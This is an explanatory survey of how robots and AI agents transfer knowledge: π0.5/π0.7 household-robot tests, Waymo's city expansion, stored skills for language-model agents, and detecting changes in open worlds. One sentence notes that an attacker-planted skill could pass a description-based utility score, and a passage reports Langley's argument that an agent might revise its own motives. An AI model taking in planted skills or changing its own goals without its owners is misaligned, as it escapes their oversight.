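The chores depended on different parts of the training. Without web data, the drawer score fell substantially, probably because that chore involves many kinds of objects, while the dishes score changed little. Scores for all four chores fell when the researchers left out data from other robots, but laundry and bed-making were generally less sensitive to other changes.

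Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own account, reports a simpler test in which the robot had to find one named object among five and put it away. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot chose the right object and the percentage in which it also put that object in the right place.

| Training data | Familiar type: chosen | Familiar type: placed | Unseen type: chosen | Unseen type: placed |
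|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86 | 83 | 94 | 94 |
| No web data | 86 | 82 | 80 | 74 |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74 | 67 | 67 | 49 |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 66 | 57 | 33 | 31 |

Web data raised the success rate by 1 percentage point with familiar types of object and 20 points with unseen types. Data from fixed arms in other homes raised it by 26 points with familiar types and 63 points with unseen types. Without the fixed-arm data, the robot chose the right unseen object only 33% of the time, compared with about 20% expected from a robot that ignored the instruction. Leaving out a source also reduced the amount of data, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

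The full model did better with unseen types of object than with familiar ones, but the two tests may not have been equally hard. The unseen objects all had to go into a drawer, while the familiar ones were split between drawers and sinks.

Black and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the steps within a chore. The robot did best when its own model, π0.5, chose them, less well when a human expert did, and worst when GPT-4, a general language model, chose them from a list. π0.5 probably did best because it had learned which steps the robot's arms could carry out, and knowing how people clean a kitchen helps a robot only if it can perform the steps.

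After training in about 100 homes, the robot still had trouble in some places with unfamiliar drawer handles, as the door robot had, and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Its arm could block the camera's view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

### Newer models and outside tests

As of October 2026, the latest model in Physical Intelligence's list of releases was π0.7, from April 2026. Its training examples include notes on how fast and how well the robot worked, and sometimes a picture of what the scene should look like after the next step. These notes let the model learn from clumsy attempts without being clumsy by default. The paper, *π0.7* (2026), goes beyond the new rooms in the main π0.5 tests to cover several kinds of robot and new combinations of skills.

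*π0.7* (2026), a post on Physical Intelligence's website, describes a robot asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which nobody had collected demonstrations. Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person told it each step. The company then used those instructions to train the part of the system that chooses steps, and the robot could do the task without the person's help.

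The company searched the training data for anything similar and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as some related data from a public collection. The training data therefore included the appliance but not the complete task. The dataset is so large that even the developers find it hard to say how new a test is.

In another test, the model folded shirts with two large industrial arms, although all its laundry examples came from other robots, mostly much smaller ones. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who controlled the arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them. People operating the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but the model grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms better. π0.5 had done very poorly at packing a bag when its examples came from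 the large arms and it was tested on the small ones.

The company also retrained π0.7 without the 20% of its robot data that covered the widest range of tasks. On short tasks that were not in its training data, this version did much worse than one trained without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, so this comparison is better evidence than the π0.5 table that variety helps.

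All of these results come from the company that makes the model. Independent tests of robots are harder to run than tests of software. *X2Real* (2026) explains that the number of available robots and rooms limits the size of such tests, and that results are hard to reproduce because institutions use different hardware and procedures. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) states that general-purpose policies still struggle in ordinary real-world settings. The study ran more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks to study the effects of conditions such as camera position, wording and table height. Even that is a small sample, since five conditions with five settings each give 3,125 combinations, so the study used a statistical model to pick the trials expected to be most informative.

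Some changes in conditions can lower a robot's success rate much more than others. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a fine-tuned policy that had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor belt. It succeeded in 24 of 25 trials under familiar conditions and 8 of 25 under changed ones, which included placing the carrot near the edge of the robot's reach. In a second task, with a shuttlecock, the policy failed all 10 trials in which the position was new but succeeded in 9 of the 10 with other changes. The combined success rate of 45% under changed conditions doesn't show this difference. After further training with a learned reward, the policy succeeded in 7 of the 10 trials with a new position.

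*SC3-Eval* (2026) describes a test that changes only the instruction. In the ordinary task, versions of π0.5 clear a table by putting each kind of object in its usual place. The reversed task keeps the same table, objects and form of instruction but swaps the destinations. Physical Intelligence ran a similar test, asking its models to put dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish tub. Its earlier models struggled to go against the pattern in their training data, but π0.7 did much better.

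Test conditions can hide part of a task's difficulty. *ScaleEvals* (2026) compares π0.5 with four other general policies on the same kind of robot, with the same starting scenes and time limits. Acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach so that the robots can run without people tidying up after each attempt. This setup makes the comparison fairer and cheaper, but it doesn't test what a robot does when a cup rolls out of reach.

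The policies in *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) pick up, open and close objects in places they were not trained in. People at three outside institutions also tested them, which is unusually strong independent checking. In the main tests, however, the researchers marked by hand where the gripper should make contact. This isolates the skill of moving correctly, but it leaves out one of the hardest parts of working in a new building, which is finding the right place to make contact, such as a door handle.

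None of these studies measures the effects of a new room, object, instruction and body on one scale, so any ranking is tentative. For a model trained in about 100 homes, a new room seems to reduce performance the least. A new type of object also has little effect if the model has learned from web pictures and can grasp the object in a familiar way, but a new mechanism, such as an odd handle, has a larger one. Earlier models did much worse on long, unfamiliar tasks and when instructions contradicted their habits. A new body that required different movements caused an equally large drop, although the shirt-folding result suggests that broad training can reduce it.

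### Borrowing a method from a related object

A robot can also transfer knowledge explicitly, one object at a time. Mitrevski, Plöger and Lakemeyer (2021), in *Ontology-Assisted Generalisation of Robot Action Execution Knowledge*, gave a robot an *ontology*, here a tree of object types in which apples and oranges, for example, are both kinds of fruit. When the robot has no method for grasping an orange, it tries one for a related object in the tree and records how well it works.

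The robot first calculates how similar the two types are:

similarity = 2 × depth of the closest shared ancestor / (depth of one type + depth of the other)

If "apple" and "orange" are both four levels down the tree and "fruit" is three levels down, the similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. The robot multiplies this by its estimate of how likely the borrowed method is to work and by the weight it gave that method before. It then uses the method with the highest result. In the experiments, the estimated chance of success was about

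(successes + 2) / (attempts + 4)

The robot's estimate of a borrowed method's reliability started at 50%. It accepted the method as reliable if the estimate reached 60%, which takes seven successes in ten attempts. If every related method is likely enough to fail, the robot should learn a new one. The tree therefore guides the robot's first attempts, and the robot gradually relies more on its own experience.

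Mitrevski and colleagues had the robot learn methods for grasping an apple, a mug, a tennis ball, a sugar box and a can of crisps and dropping them into a drawer, with 25 attempts at each action. The robot then tried both actions on ten other objects, ten times each. It succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts at grasping and 79 of 100 at dropping objects into the drawer. It found a reliable method for grasping six of the ten objects and for dropping nine into the drawer.

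The wine glass shows why the robot has to keep separate records for each action. The robot grasped the glass successfully 8 times out of 10 using its method for grasping the mug. It succeeded only once when it used the mug's method for stowing, and a few glasses broke during the experiment. The mug and the glass are equally closely related in both cases, but a glass can break in a drop that a mug would survive.

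Physical similarity sometimes mattered more than the tree suggested. The robot happened to try the sugar box's method first on a tomato can, and it grasped the can 8 times out of 10. The apple's method worked on a banana only 4 times out of 10, and even those grasps squashed the banana. A banana is better grasped from above, but the researchers had limited the robot to approaching from the side.

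It is easy to see why this robot chose or stopped using a method, which is much harder with π0.5. The robot also needed only 125 practice attempts per action. But it can borrow methods only for objects already in its tree, and it has to recognise them first. Its camera system mistook the wine glass for a can of crisps and a ball for an apple, so the researchers treated these objects as correctly recognised. They also judged by eye whether each attempt had succeeded. They didn't test the ten objects without borrowed methods, so the success rates don't measure how much borrowing helped.

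### Driverless taxis in new cities

Driverless taxis provide evidence from many millions of miles of public use. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. It reuses its driving software and sensors from city to city. Before it opens in a new one, its staff drive the streets to map lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in detail, then test the cars with a person at the wheel and adjust the software where local conditions cause trouble.

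Waymo says its system generalises well and that new cities need less and less extra work. Checking this independently would require comparing the system's performance in a new city before and after local preparation. Crash records can't provide that comparison, because they start only after the company has decided the cars are ready.

In 2024, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* of the company's driverless taxis and human drivers. The taxis drove 7.1 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They were in 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.68 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 0.6 crashes with an injury, against 2.80. Their police-reported crash rate was significantly lower than the human rate in Phoenix and San Francisco individually, but they had driven too little in Los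 Angeles for a useful result.

In 2025, a follow-up in the same journal covered 56.7 million miles and added Austin. Waymo's taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human rate would predict. This is good evidence that the taxis can be safer than human drivers in more than one city. It is weaker evidence about transfer, because Waymo chose the cities and the boundaries of each service area, the comparison leaves out motorways, and the cars had maps of every street they used.

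The taxis can also ask remote staff about confusing situations, though Waymo says the staff don't steer the cars. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and many of the taxis stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm, and that so many asked at once that the answers came late. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The crash rates therefore don't show how the cars would do without remote staff.

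Crash rates also don't count mistakes that happen not to injure anyone. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children, including some after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo recalled the software that December. A similar case had occurred in Atlanta, so the fault may not have been specific to Austin. The cars may have been making the same mistake in older service areas, where nobody had counted it.

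## Reusing written skills and memories on later tasks

The robot that tried a mug's grasp on a wine glass chose that grasp from explicit records of what had worked before. Agents built on language models can also keep such records as *stored skills*, procedures they write down after one task and retrieve for later ones.

Three systems did much to establish the approach. Voyager (2023) played Minecraft and saved each skill it learned as a program it could call again. ExpeL drew general lessons from its earlier attempts at tasks and wrote them in plain language. Agent Workflow Memory turned completed web tasks into written routines. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and reports that all three learned from whole tasks. Its experiments suggest that this is often a mistake.

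### From a finished task to a stored skill

One test task was to order all the weightlifting benches in an online shopping cart. When the agent finishes, the software around it prompts the model to write a skill, which consists of a short description and a procedure. A skill based on the whole order can keep details that apply only to that order; here, the agent wrote a function whose default search term was the product's name. When it wrote separate skills for parts of the task, they covered logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, which other purchases also require.

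The procedure may also be wrong. The agents in this study wrote skills whether or not they had succeeded, and between 75% and 83% of the skills came from tasks they had failed. Other systems test a skill before storing it. In *SkillEarth* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents learned from recorded examples how to analyse satellite images. The first draft of a skill could be too specific to its example, or unclear about which tool's output the next tool needed, so the system tried each skill on its original problem, compared the result with a known answer, and revised the parts that needed it.

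Storing the skill can also cause problems. When a new text skill's description closely matched an old one's, Feng and colleagues' software replaced the old procedure with the new one. This limits duplication, but a bad procedure can overwrite a good one. A library that never replaces procedures keeps the good ones, but it also keeps all the bad and outdated ones.

To retrieve skills for a later task, the software converts the task's instruction and each skill's description into lists of numbers called *embeddings*, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares them by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. The agent receives up to five skills with a similarity above 0.30. Because the comparison ignores the skills' procedures, it could retrieve a skill for cancelling an order when the agent needs to place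 one. An irrelevant skill can distract the model even if it is otherwise harmless.

Finally, the agent has to apply what it retrieved. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did this badly in one test with code skills based on whole tasks. Its success rate fell from 27.3% without stored skills to 1.0% with them. In 69% of tasks, it stopped within two steps because it called the retrieved function once and did nothing more. Without stored skills, it stopped that early in 0.2% of tasks.

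### Whole tasks or subtasks, text or code

Feng and colleagues tested 11 language models on three sets of long tasks. AppWorld has 417 tasks involving nine simulated apps, OfficeBench has 300 involving email, documents and spreadsheets, and KramaBench has 92 questions about scientific data files. One version of the agent worked through each task in a single run and wrote one skill at the end. Another planned one subtask at a time, carried it out, summarised the result and wrote a skill for that subtask.

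Each version stored its skills either as text notes or as Python functions. The researchers compared each version with and without its stored skills, so the differences measure the skills' functional utility. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, though KramaBench also gives partial credit.

| | Whole task: no skills | Text | Code | Subtasks: no skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
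| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AppWorld | 68.1 | 58.0 | 52.3 | 68.3 | 72.4 | 77.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AppWorld | 27.3 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, AppWorld | 7.4 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 27.3 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| 11 models, AppWorld | 10.4 | 9.3 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 |
| 11 models, all three tests | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

On average over all models and tests, whole-task skills lowered success by 1.2 points when stored as text and 4.1 points when stored as code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as code.

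The effects on individual models were often much larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the strongest model in the study on AppWorld, lost 10.1 points there with whole-task text skills and 15.8 with whole-task code skills. With subtask skills, it gained 4.1 points from text and 9.2 from code. Qwen3-235B gained 10.6 points from whole-task text skills, but it started at only 7.4%. Whole-task skills tended to help only where a model did very badly without them. Subtask skills could also lower scores, and Gemma-3-27B lost 5 points on OfficeBench when it used them as text.

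GPT-OSS-120B accounts for almost half of the average loss from whole-task code skills. The other ten models lose about 2.5 points on average. The average gain from subtask code skills is small, at 0.5 points. However, when the researchers reran four of the models with the tasks in a different order, all four average effects kept their direction and rough size. For subtask text skills, the gain in those models was 3.8 points in the original order and 3.6 in the new one.

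Dividing a task into subtasks sometimes helped more than stored skills. Qwen3-235B's success rate on AppWorld rose from 7.4% to 27.3% with subtasks alone, and text skills added another 8.2 points. With subtasks, the agents also processed 1.2 to 2.2 times as much text per task.

To test whether the benefit came from the skills or from the agent using them, the researchers gave the whole-task agent subtask skills, about as many per task as it had received from its own library. It scored 12.4 points higher on AppWorld than with no skills and about the same as with none on the other two tests, whereas its own skills had lowered its score on all three. This is good evidence that the skills themselves matter, although the researchers tried it with only two models. One was GPT-OSS-120B, whose collapse makes the whole-task skills look especially bad.

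The researchers attribute the difference to subtasks that different tasks share. Buying a bench and returning a lamp both require logging in, though they otherwise have little in common. Failure may also contribute to the difference by affecting whole-task skills more than subtask skills. If an agent logs in correctly and then orders the wrong item, a subtask skill keeps the login procedure separate from the mistake, while a whole-task skill stores both together. The researchers take failure not to explain the difference because both kinds of skill came from failed tasks at similar rates, but those rates don't measure how much each kind was affected.

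### Predicting which skills will help

Feng and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate a skill's usefulness before an agent tries it. They compare the skill with N task instructions, and c_j is its cosine similarity to task j. *Specificity* measures how closely the skill matches the task it most resembles:

specificity = probability that the largest c_j is at least as high as the similarity between two randomly chosen tasks

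*Abstractness* measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread over the tasks. The similarities first become shares that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(c_j / 0.1) / (sum of exp(c_k / 0.1) over all N tasks)

H = −(sum of p_j × ln p_j over all N tasks)

abstractness = exp(H) / N

The quantity exp(H) is the effective number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. It equals N if all the shares are equal, and is close to 1 if a single task has nearly all of the total. The researchers then multiply the two measures:

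utility = specificity × abstractness

Suppose there are four tasks, and the similarities between the six possible pairs of tasks are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Three skills might score as follows:

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order every weightlifting bench in the cart | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Log in to the shop and open the cart | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
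| Work carefully | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The login skill's highest similarity, 0.5, is at least as high as four of the six similarities between tasks, so its specificity is 4/6. Its total is split across the four tasks in shares of about 37%, 37%, 13% and 13%, which gives an effective number of 3.58 tasks. More than 99% of the bench skill's total is on one task, so its effective number is 1.05.

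Ranked on one measure alone, the top skill would be the bench skill for specificity and "Work carefully" for abstractness. In the experiments, skills that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other. As either measure increased, the subtask agent's success first rose and then fell. Adding the two measures predicted success about as well as multiplying them.

The researchers then sorted the tasks into groups by the average utility of the skills the agent had retrieved for them. From the lowest group to the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. With ten groups, the rank correlations between utility and success were 0.98 and 0.95. These correlations are between group averages, so they don't show that utility can predict a single task's result nearly as precisely.

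High-utility skills might also turn up mainly for tasks that were easy anyway. To rule this out, the researchers split each skill library in half by utility and ran the whole-task agent on the same tasks with each half, giving it the same number of skills per task. The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons (two kinds of library on three tests). With whole-task skills on AppWorld, success was 15.4% with the high half and 10.2% with the low half. For the subtask libraries, the advantage was only 0.9 to 2.5 points, and any one of those differences could be due to chance. Easier tasks can't explain the result, though the two halves may have differed in ways other than utility.

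The score depends only on the skills' descriptions and the task instructions, so it doesn't measure whether a procedure works. If the shop changes its login page, the login skill will fail every time and still score 0.60. A skill with steps copied from a failed attempt, or one that an attacker has planted, can also score well if its description sounds relevant. The score applies only to the tasks on the list, so it can mislead if later tasks are different. Scoring takes little effort and helps find skills that are too narrow or too vague, but someone still has to run the others to find out which are correct.

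### Knowledge of procedures and knowledge of a place

Knowing how to process a refund can help an agent in many shops, while knowing that one shop's refund button is on the invoice page helps only in that shop, though it may help with many tasks there. *Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) tested such site-specific knowledge on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites.

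They started with recordings of people doing 179 of the tasks. From these, their software built a map of each site, listing its pages, the actions on each page, routines from the recordings, and the site's vocabulary (for example, that "MR" means "merge request"). The software replaced specific values with placeholders, so "Click John Smith" became "Click {customer_name}". An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then attempted all the tasks with no stored knowledge, with only the recordings, and with both the recordings and the maps. The table shows its success rates.

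| Tasks | No stored knowledge | Recordings | Recordings and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 812 | 14.2% | 23.3% | 28.2% |
| 179 with a recording | 19.6% | 24.0% | 33.0% |
| 633 without a recording | 12.6% | 23.1% | 26.9% |

The recordings raised success by 10.5 points on tasks that nobody had demonstrated, and the maps added another 3.8 points. Surprisingly, the recordings helped less on the tasks they covered, raising success by 4.4 points.

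The gains also depended heavily on the site. The recordings led to about 74 more successes, about 48 of them on a discussion forum. The maps led to about 40 more, 33 of them on two sites with complicated pages, one for hosting code and one for managing a shop. On the 48 tasks that involved several sites, the agent completed one without this stored knowledge and none with it.

Some of the improvement from the maps may have come from the agent looking things up more often, rather than from the maps' structure. The agent's instructions explained how to use the maps, and it made about 12 tool calls per task when it had them. With only the recordings, it made about one call per task, and none on at least half the tasks.

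These results fit the theorem that an agent able to reach many goals in one environment must have a model of it. A map can serve many goals because a site's pages and buttons stay the same when the task changes. It is therefore of little use on an unrelated site, and it may mislead an agent after a redesign. Feng, Sharma and Maamari designed their maps so that people or software could update them, but in the experiment they switched updating off and reset the sites to the same state before each run, so they tested transfer to new tasks but not to changed websites.

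### Giving one model's skills to another

Stored skills are ordinary files, so people can copy them from one model to another. Developers already share skills this way, and many write and test them on the most capable models. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when weaker models use these skills.

The researchers started with published skills that helped a strong model. For example, Anthropic's spreadsheet skill raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.0% to 67.5%. The researchers gave these skills to weaker models, then adapted them to each one. Their software ran the strong and weak models on the same practice tasks, converted each run into a list of labelled steps, and compared the lists. A language model then edited the skill to address the differences. In one recorded case, the weak model recalculated a workbook but didn't reopen it to check the cells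 it had edited, so an adapted skill might require that check.

The software repeated this up to six times and kept the version that did best on 30 validation tasks. The table shows success rates on separate test tasks.

| Weak model and type of task | No skill | Original skill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
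| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, financial documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, financial documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

The original skill did more harm than good in six of the eight cases. Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model adds steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before editing it, while a weak model doesn't. This would explain why the same skill can be useful to one model and harmful to another.

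The adapted skills led to higher scores than no skill in all eight cases, but in seven the gain was under 9 points. On financial documents, GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 1.5 points is one more correct answer out of 70. The gains over the original skills look larger, at 4.7 to 23 points, partly because the original skills had often lowered the score.

Writing out the missing steps also helped the strong model. With the adapted spreadsheet skills, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3%, depending on which weak model the skills were adapted for. GPT-5.4 had probably been doing those steps inconsistently.

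The adapted spreadsheet skills also worked better than the original ones on a related task, in which the model answers a question about a table by writing in a cell. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 44.4% with the original skill and 69.2% with the adapted one, and GPT-5.4 mini's was 75.6% and 77.6%. Lan and colleagues don't report how the models did on this task without a skill, so it is unclear whether using either skill was better than using none. The method requires a strong model that can already do the practice tasks, and it is unlikely to help when the weak model can't carry out a step even with clear instructions.

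Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkill*, had more success with unmodified skills. Their system reads public documentation and other web pages, writes skills for a task, and tests them with its own checks. On SkillsBench, a set of tasks from 11 fields, these skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 25.5% to 43.6%. The skills Opus 4.6 wrote also improved four weaker models. Skills it wrote with another method, AutoSkill, made the weaker models perform worse than they did with no skills.

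OpenSkill's result is compatible with Lan and colleagues' findings because the two studies tested different things. OpenSkill wrote new skills for each task, and the weaker models used them on the same tasks, so only the model changed. Lan and colleagues' skills were general guides to a type of work, so a weak model also had to figure out how to apply them to its specific task.

OpenSkill's own checks were a rough guide to quality. In a sample of 84 cases, 58 passed these checks, but 25 of those scored zero on the real test. More revision could also make the skills worse. On a set of social reasoning problems, Opus 4.6 scored 81.6% without any skill, 82.7% with skills revised for up to three rounds, and 78.0% with skills revised for up to ten. Yan and colleagues suggest that the later versions fitted OpenSkill's checks too closely.

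### When the type of task changes midway

A library that an agent builds over months must also stay useful when the work changes. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with SpeedRunner, a system that stores skills as code. After every ten tasks, a coding agent searches the records of past attempts for repeated failures, then adds, rewrites or deletes functions. It can't replay old tasks to test its changes, because many real jobs don't offer a second attempt.

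SpeedRunner made code skills work well in three simulated worlds. In BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, it raised the success rate from about 67% to nearly 100%. The model also had to write only about an eighth as much text, because it could call one function for a routine that it would otherwise have worked out step by step.

Feng and colleagues found that text skills were better on average, but several differences between the studies could explain this. Feng and colleagues kept one skill per task or subtask, while SpeedRunner combines what it learns from many attempts. Huang and colleagues' tasks were also more alike, which makes a fixed routine more useful. For their comparison with text, they used a single set of instructions that grew over time, rather than separate notes retrieved when relevant.

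Huang and colleagues tested a change of task in ScienceWorld's simulated experiments. An agent learned from 200 attempts at tasks involving electricity, then switched to classification tasks and kept its library. They compared SpeedRunner with ASI, which adds functions but never revises them, and with a method that rewrites the agent's written instructions. Immediately after the switch, all three fell back to about the level of an agent with no memory, probably because the two kinds of task require largely different procedures.

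SpeedRunner then learned the new tasks best, and it ended with about 40 functions where ASI had about 160. The researchers also tested each agent on electricity again and compared the results with those from before the switch:

| Method | Change in success on the old tasks | Change in cost on the old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SpeedRunner | −3.3 points | −27.1% |
| ASI | +4.4 points | +40.6% |
| Rewritten instructions | −5.6 points | +6.8% |

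Each method attempted 30 test tasks in each of three runs, and success changed by only three to five of those 90 attempts, too few to establish which method best retains what it learned. The differences in cost are much larger. ASI kept everything it had learned, but using its library on the old tasks became more expensive. SpeedRunner's revisions made the old tasks cheaper with little or no loss of success.

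## Noticing that old knowledge has failed and learning what replaces it

SpeedRunner reviewed its skill library after every ten tasks, whether or not anything had changed. That schedule would be too slow for a robot whose building gets new latches overnight. If nobody tells the robot about the latches, its first evidence of the change is a door that stays shut, which can also happen for other reasons.

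### Langley's problem and the SAIL-ON programme

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) specifies this problem by its inputs and outputs. An agent starts with expertise that works acceptably in some range of environments. The environment then changes suddenly and without warning, the agent's performance falls, and it gets only limited experience of the new conditions. The agent must determine when the change happened and revise its expertise so that its performance is acceptable again.

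Langley credits the problem to SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2019 the programme listed nine kinds of novelty, in object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Its organisers tentatively ranked them by difficulty. Langley drew a testable hypothesis from this ranking, that agents should recover more easily from new kinds of object than from changes in how things interact.

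Noticing that old knowledge has failed and learning what replaces it is harder than the situation in Richens and Everitt's theorems, where someone tells the agent what has changed. The usual machine learning methods also don't fit this problem well. Reinforcement learning typically needs many runs in a simulator, and nobody has a simulator of a place that has just changed in an unknown way.

Every learner needs assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, but Langley (2022) warns in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* that some researchers took "open-world" to mean that a learner could do without them. The most useful assumption is that only a few things in the world change at a time. If only the latches are new, nearly everything the robot knows about doors is still true, and it can look for an explanation close to its old beliefs instead of starting again.

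Langley proposes measuring success by plotting performance over time and marking each change. The curve should drop after a change and climb again as the agent adapts. He also suggests measuring separately how long the agent takes to detect the change and how fast it improves afterwards. Two robots might both need 100 doors to recover, one because it noticed the change late and the other because it noticed at once but learned slowly, so they would need different fixes.

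### From a failed prediction to a repair

An agent can notice a failure only if it expected a different result. Before a robot presses a door handle, it has to predict that the handle will go down, the latch will release and the door will move. It then compares each prediction with what happened. If the handle went down but the door stayed shut, the error is probably in what the robot believes about latches or about which way the door opens, rather than in its grip.

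A single failure might be noise, so an agent has to decide whether to try again or conclude that something has changed and find out what. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right. A cross current or a misaligned propeller could cause this. Stopping the motor would help to tell which, because a current would still carry the vehicle sideways. An agent needs causal knowledge to design such a test.

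The agent should then change only the belief that failed. If the vehicle is in a current, it should adjust its steering and leave its model of the propeller alone. A wrong repair can do more damage than the original fault, so it helps to make repairs provisional. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that holds beliefs at three levels, lasting for one attempt at a task, for repeated attempts at the same task, or for all tasks. The agent can try out a revision at the lowest level, where it disappears after the attempt, and move it up only if it works.

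Meanwhile the agent still has to act. The door robot can push more gently, avoid anything it can't undo, or stop and call someone, although language-model agents seldom give up on an impossible task unless developers have trained them to. Langley adds that some changes make the original mission impossible. For example, a runner with a ruined knee may take up coaching. Langley argues that a complete theory should also explain how an agent revises its own motives. If a drone has a damaged rotor, though, its owners might prefer to choose its new mission themselves.

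### False alarms and late detection

Suppose that pressing a lever normally fails for one door in ten, and that the robot reports a change after a certain number of failures in a row. If each attempt fails with probability p, the average number of attempts until k failures in a row is

(1/p^k − 1) / (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, this gives the average time between false alarms, and with a higher p, the average delay before the robot notices that the latches have changed.

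| The robot reports a change after | Doors between false alarms | Doors until it notices, if half now fail | Doors until it notices, if a fifth now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 failures in a row | 110 | 6 | 30 |
| 3 failures in a row | 1,110 | 14 | 155 |
| 4 failures in a row | 11,110 | 30 | 780 |

Requiring one more failure before raising an alarm makes false alarms about ten times rarer. It also roughly doubles the delay in detecting a large change and makes the delay about five times longer for a small one. A robot that almost never raises a false alarm could therefore work for days with slightly faulty knowledge.

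The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the latches change once in 10,000 doors, and a false alarm does as much harm as five failed openings. Waiting for three failures then does as much harm as about 51 failed openings per 10,000 doors, nearly all of it from false alarms. Waiting for four does as much harm as about 17. But if each extra failure after the change might break a handle, and so does 20 times as much harm, the totals are about 157 for three failures and 245 for four, so it is better to wait for three.

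Counting runs also discards evidence, because a single success resets the count. Statisticians often use a *cumulative sum* instead, a method E. S. Page published in 1954. If the robot suspects that half the openings now fail, each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to a running total, and each success subtracts 0.59, though the total never goes below zero. Two failures, a success and two more failures give 5.8, which is stronger evidence than three failures in a row, at 4.8. But the robot has to guess the new failure rate, and under open-world uncertainty the guess may be poor.

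Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, found the same trade-off in an agent that plays a version of Minecraft. Its visual detector had learned to compress and rebuild small patches of ordinary images from the game, so a patch it rebuilt badly probably showed something unfamiliar. When they set the detector to catch 95% of the games that contained a new object, it raised false alarms in 69% of ordinary games. A stricter setting reduced false alarms to 19% of ordinary games but caught only 67% of the games with a new object.

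At the stricter setting, 95% of the detector's alarms were correct, largely because most of the test games contained something new. If only one game in a hundred did, about 3% of the alarms would be correct.

Small error rates also add up over time. Another detector, which watched the other characters in the game, raised false alarms in 3 of 150 unchanged games (2%). At that rate, an agent has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 games.

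### Two agents that replan after surprises

Muhammad and colleagues tested their agent in Polycraft, the same modified version of Minecraft that Goel and colleagues later used. To complete its task of making a pogo stick, the agent has to cut down trees, turn the wood into planks and sticks, make a tap, collect rubber from a tree, and combine everything at a crafting table. It starts with all the knowledge this requires, written as facts and rules, and a planning program works out the sequence of actions.

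After each action, the agent compares the whole scene with what its rules predict. In one experiment, a fence appeared around the crafting table just as the agent obtained its last ingredient for a pogo stick. The agent had never seen a fence, but its rules treated every material as breakable unless marked otherwise. It therefore made a new plan that included breaking through the fence, and finished the pogo stick.

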